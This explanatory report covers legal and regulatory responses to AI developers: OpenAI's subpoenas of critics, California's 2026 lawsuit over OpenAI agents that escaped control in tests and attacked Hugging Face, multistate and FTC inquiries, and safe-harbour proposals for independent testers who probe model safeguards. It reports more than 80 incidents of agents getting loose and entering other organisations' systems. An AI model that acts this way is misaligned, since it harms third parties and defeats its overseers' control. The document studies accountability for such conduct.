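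Critics of a developer can also face legal demands. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on the Midas Project and on Nathan Calvin of Encode, asking for their communications with lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and others. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company was looking for links to Elon Musk, whom it was fighting in court. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". A small group that expects a similar demand may hesitate to accuse a large developer.

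### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The California attorney general's office has gone further than any other official body in acting against a frontier developer over the behaviour of its unreleased models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He served a subpoena around the start of October as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) invited anyone with information to come forward. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

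According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models, and by letting its agents into other organisations' systems. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. Neither claim requires him to show that OpenAI released a model, so the same legal theories could in principle apply to a model available only to partners.

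OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the basic event isn't in doubt. The dispute is over whether the company could have foreseen it, whether its safety statements were misleading, and whether its testing was a nuisance. No court has ruled on these questions. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The figure of 80 incidents in much of the coverage is easy to misread. Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI informed his office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents in tests. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred the distinction when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

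He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint, via CyberScoop, as saying the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. If the complaint is accurate, even a state official with subpoena power had trouble getting information the company had redacted.

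The suit asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting differently, but the other demands probably matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

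The case may be most useful to outsiders for what it reveals. Each side must hand over evidence during discovery. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor cited in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), thinks discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that this depends on the parties not settling first. Judges can also seal documents that contain trade secrets.

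An ordinary person couldn't have brought this case, because only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalties and a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. Someone who has never been able to buy access to a restricted model would struggle to show that its developer caused them such a loss. Public Citizen and other non-profits nevertheless sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days earlier to stop further AI development, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a summary of a MediaPost article in the Russian trade publication Sostav.

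### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

California was the first state to sue OpenAI over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Earlier state suits against OpenAI mostly concern harm to ordinary ChatGPT users. But the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states had jointly demanded that the company explain the Hugging Face attack. The states also told OpenAI to preserve its records, which could be important if one of them later sues.

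The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September. Myrow describes the inquiry as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed that incident. The agency hasn't publicly accused any developer of breaking the law as part of the inquiry, and Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

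The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and can compel companies to answer detailed questions. If a developer promised customers that it vets every partner and then accepted some without checks, the agency could treat the promise as deceptive. Deception would be harder to show if the developer never described its vetting precisely, which gives developers a reason to stay vague.

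Members of Congress can get answers sooner. Greg Casar received a reply from Anthropic within weeks, though he found it incomplete. A single member can't force a company to answer, but a company that ignores a member's questions risks facing them again at a public hearing.

### Protection for independent testers

Researchers who find flaws in AI models also face risks. Developers' terms often forbid attempts to get past safeguards, which is what a safety tester needs to do. A tester could lose an account or, in the worst case, face a claim under computer-crime or copyright law.

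In 2024 Shayne Longpre and his co-authors proposed that developers offer two "safe harbours" to people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The legal one would be a promise not to sue them, and the technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Since a developer can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker, universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or the developer could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

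A second paper in 2025, also led by Longpre, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and asked developers to accept reports about many kinds of harm, not only traditional security bugs. It also proposed a shared centre to pass reports to every affected company, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

Governments and companies have adopted parts of these ideas. The US Justice Department had already told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers with hacking. But in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting people who test AI models from copyright law's rules on bypassing digital locks. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a template safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Gold Eagle is a kind of shared centre, but it covers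 flaws in ordinary software, not in AI models.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the others. Developers who sign it promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. They also promise to give an adequate number of such evaluators free access to their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and to publish their criteria for choosing the evaluators. Developers still make the selection, though, and it isn't clear how they apply these commitments to a model that only approved partners can use.

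Neither of Longpre's proposals would help someone who can't access the model. A promise not to suspend accounts doesn't help a person without one, and a reporting form is useful only to somebody who has found a flaw. A safe harbour for good-faith research probably wouldn't cover borrowing a partner's login, because that is unauthorised access. A researcher outside the programme can test Fable 5.2 and report a weakness that Mythos 5.2 probably shares. To confirm that Mythos shares it, they would need a partner to run the same test, and agreeing to do so might breach the partner's terms of access.
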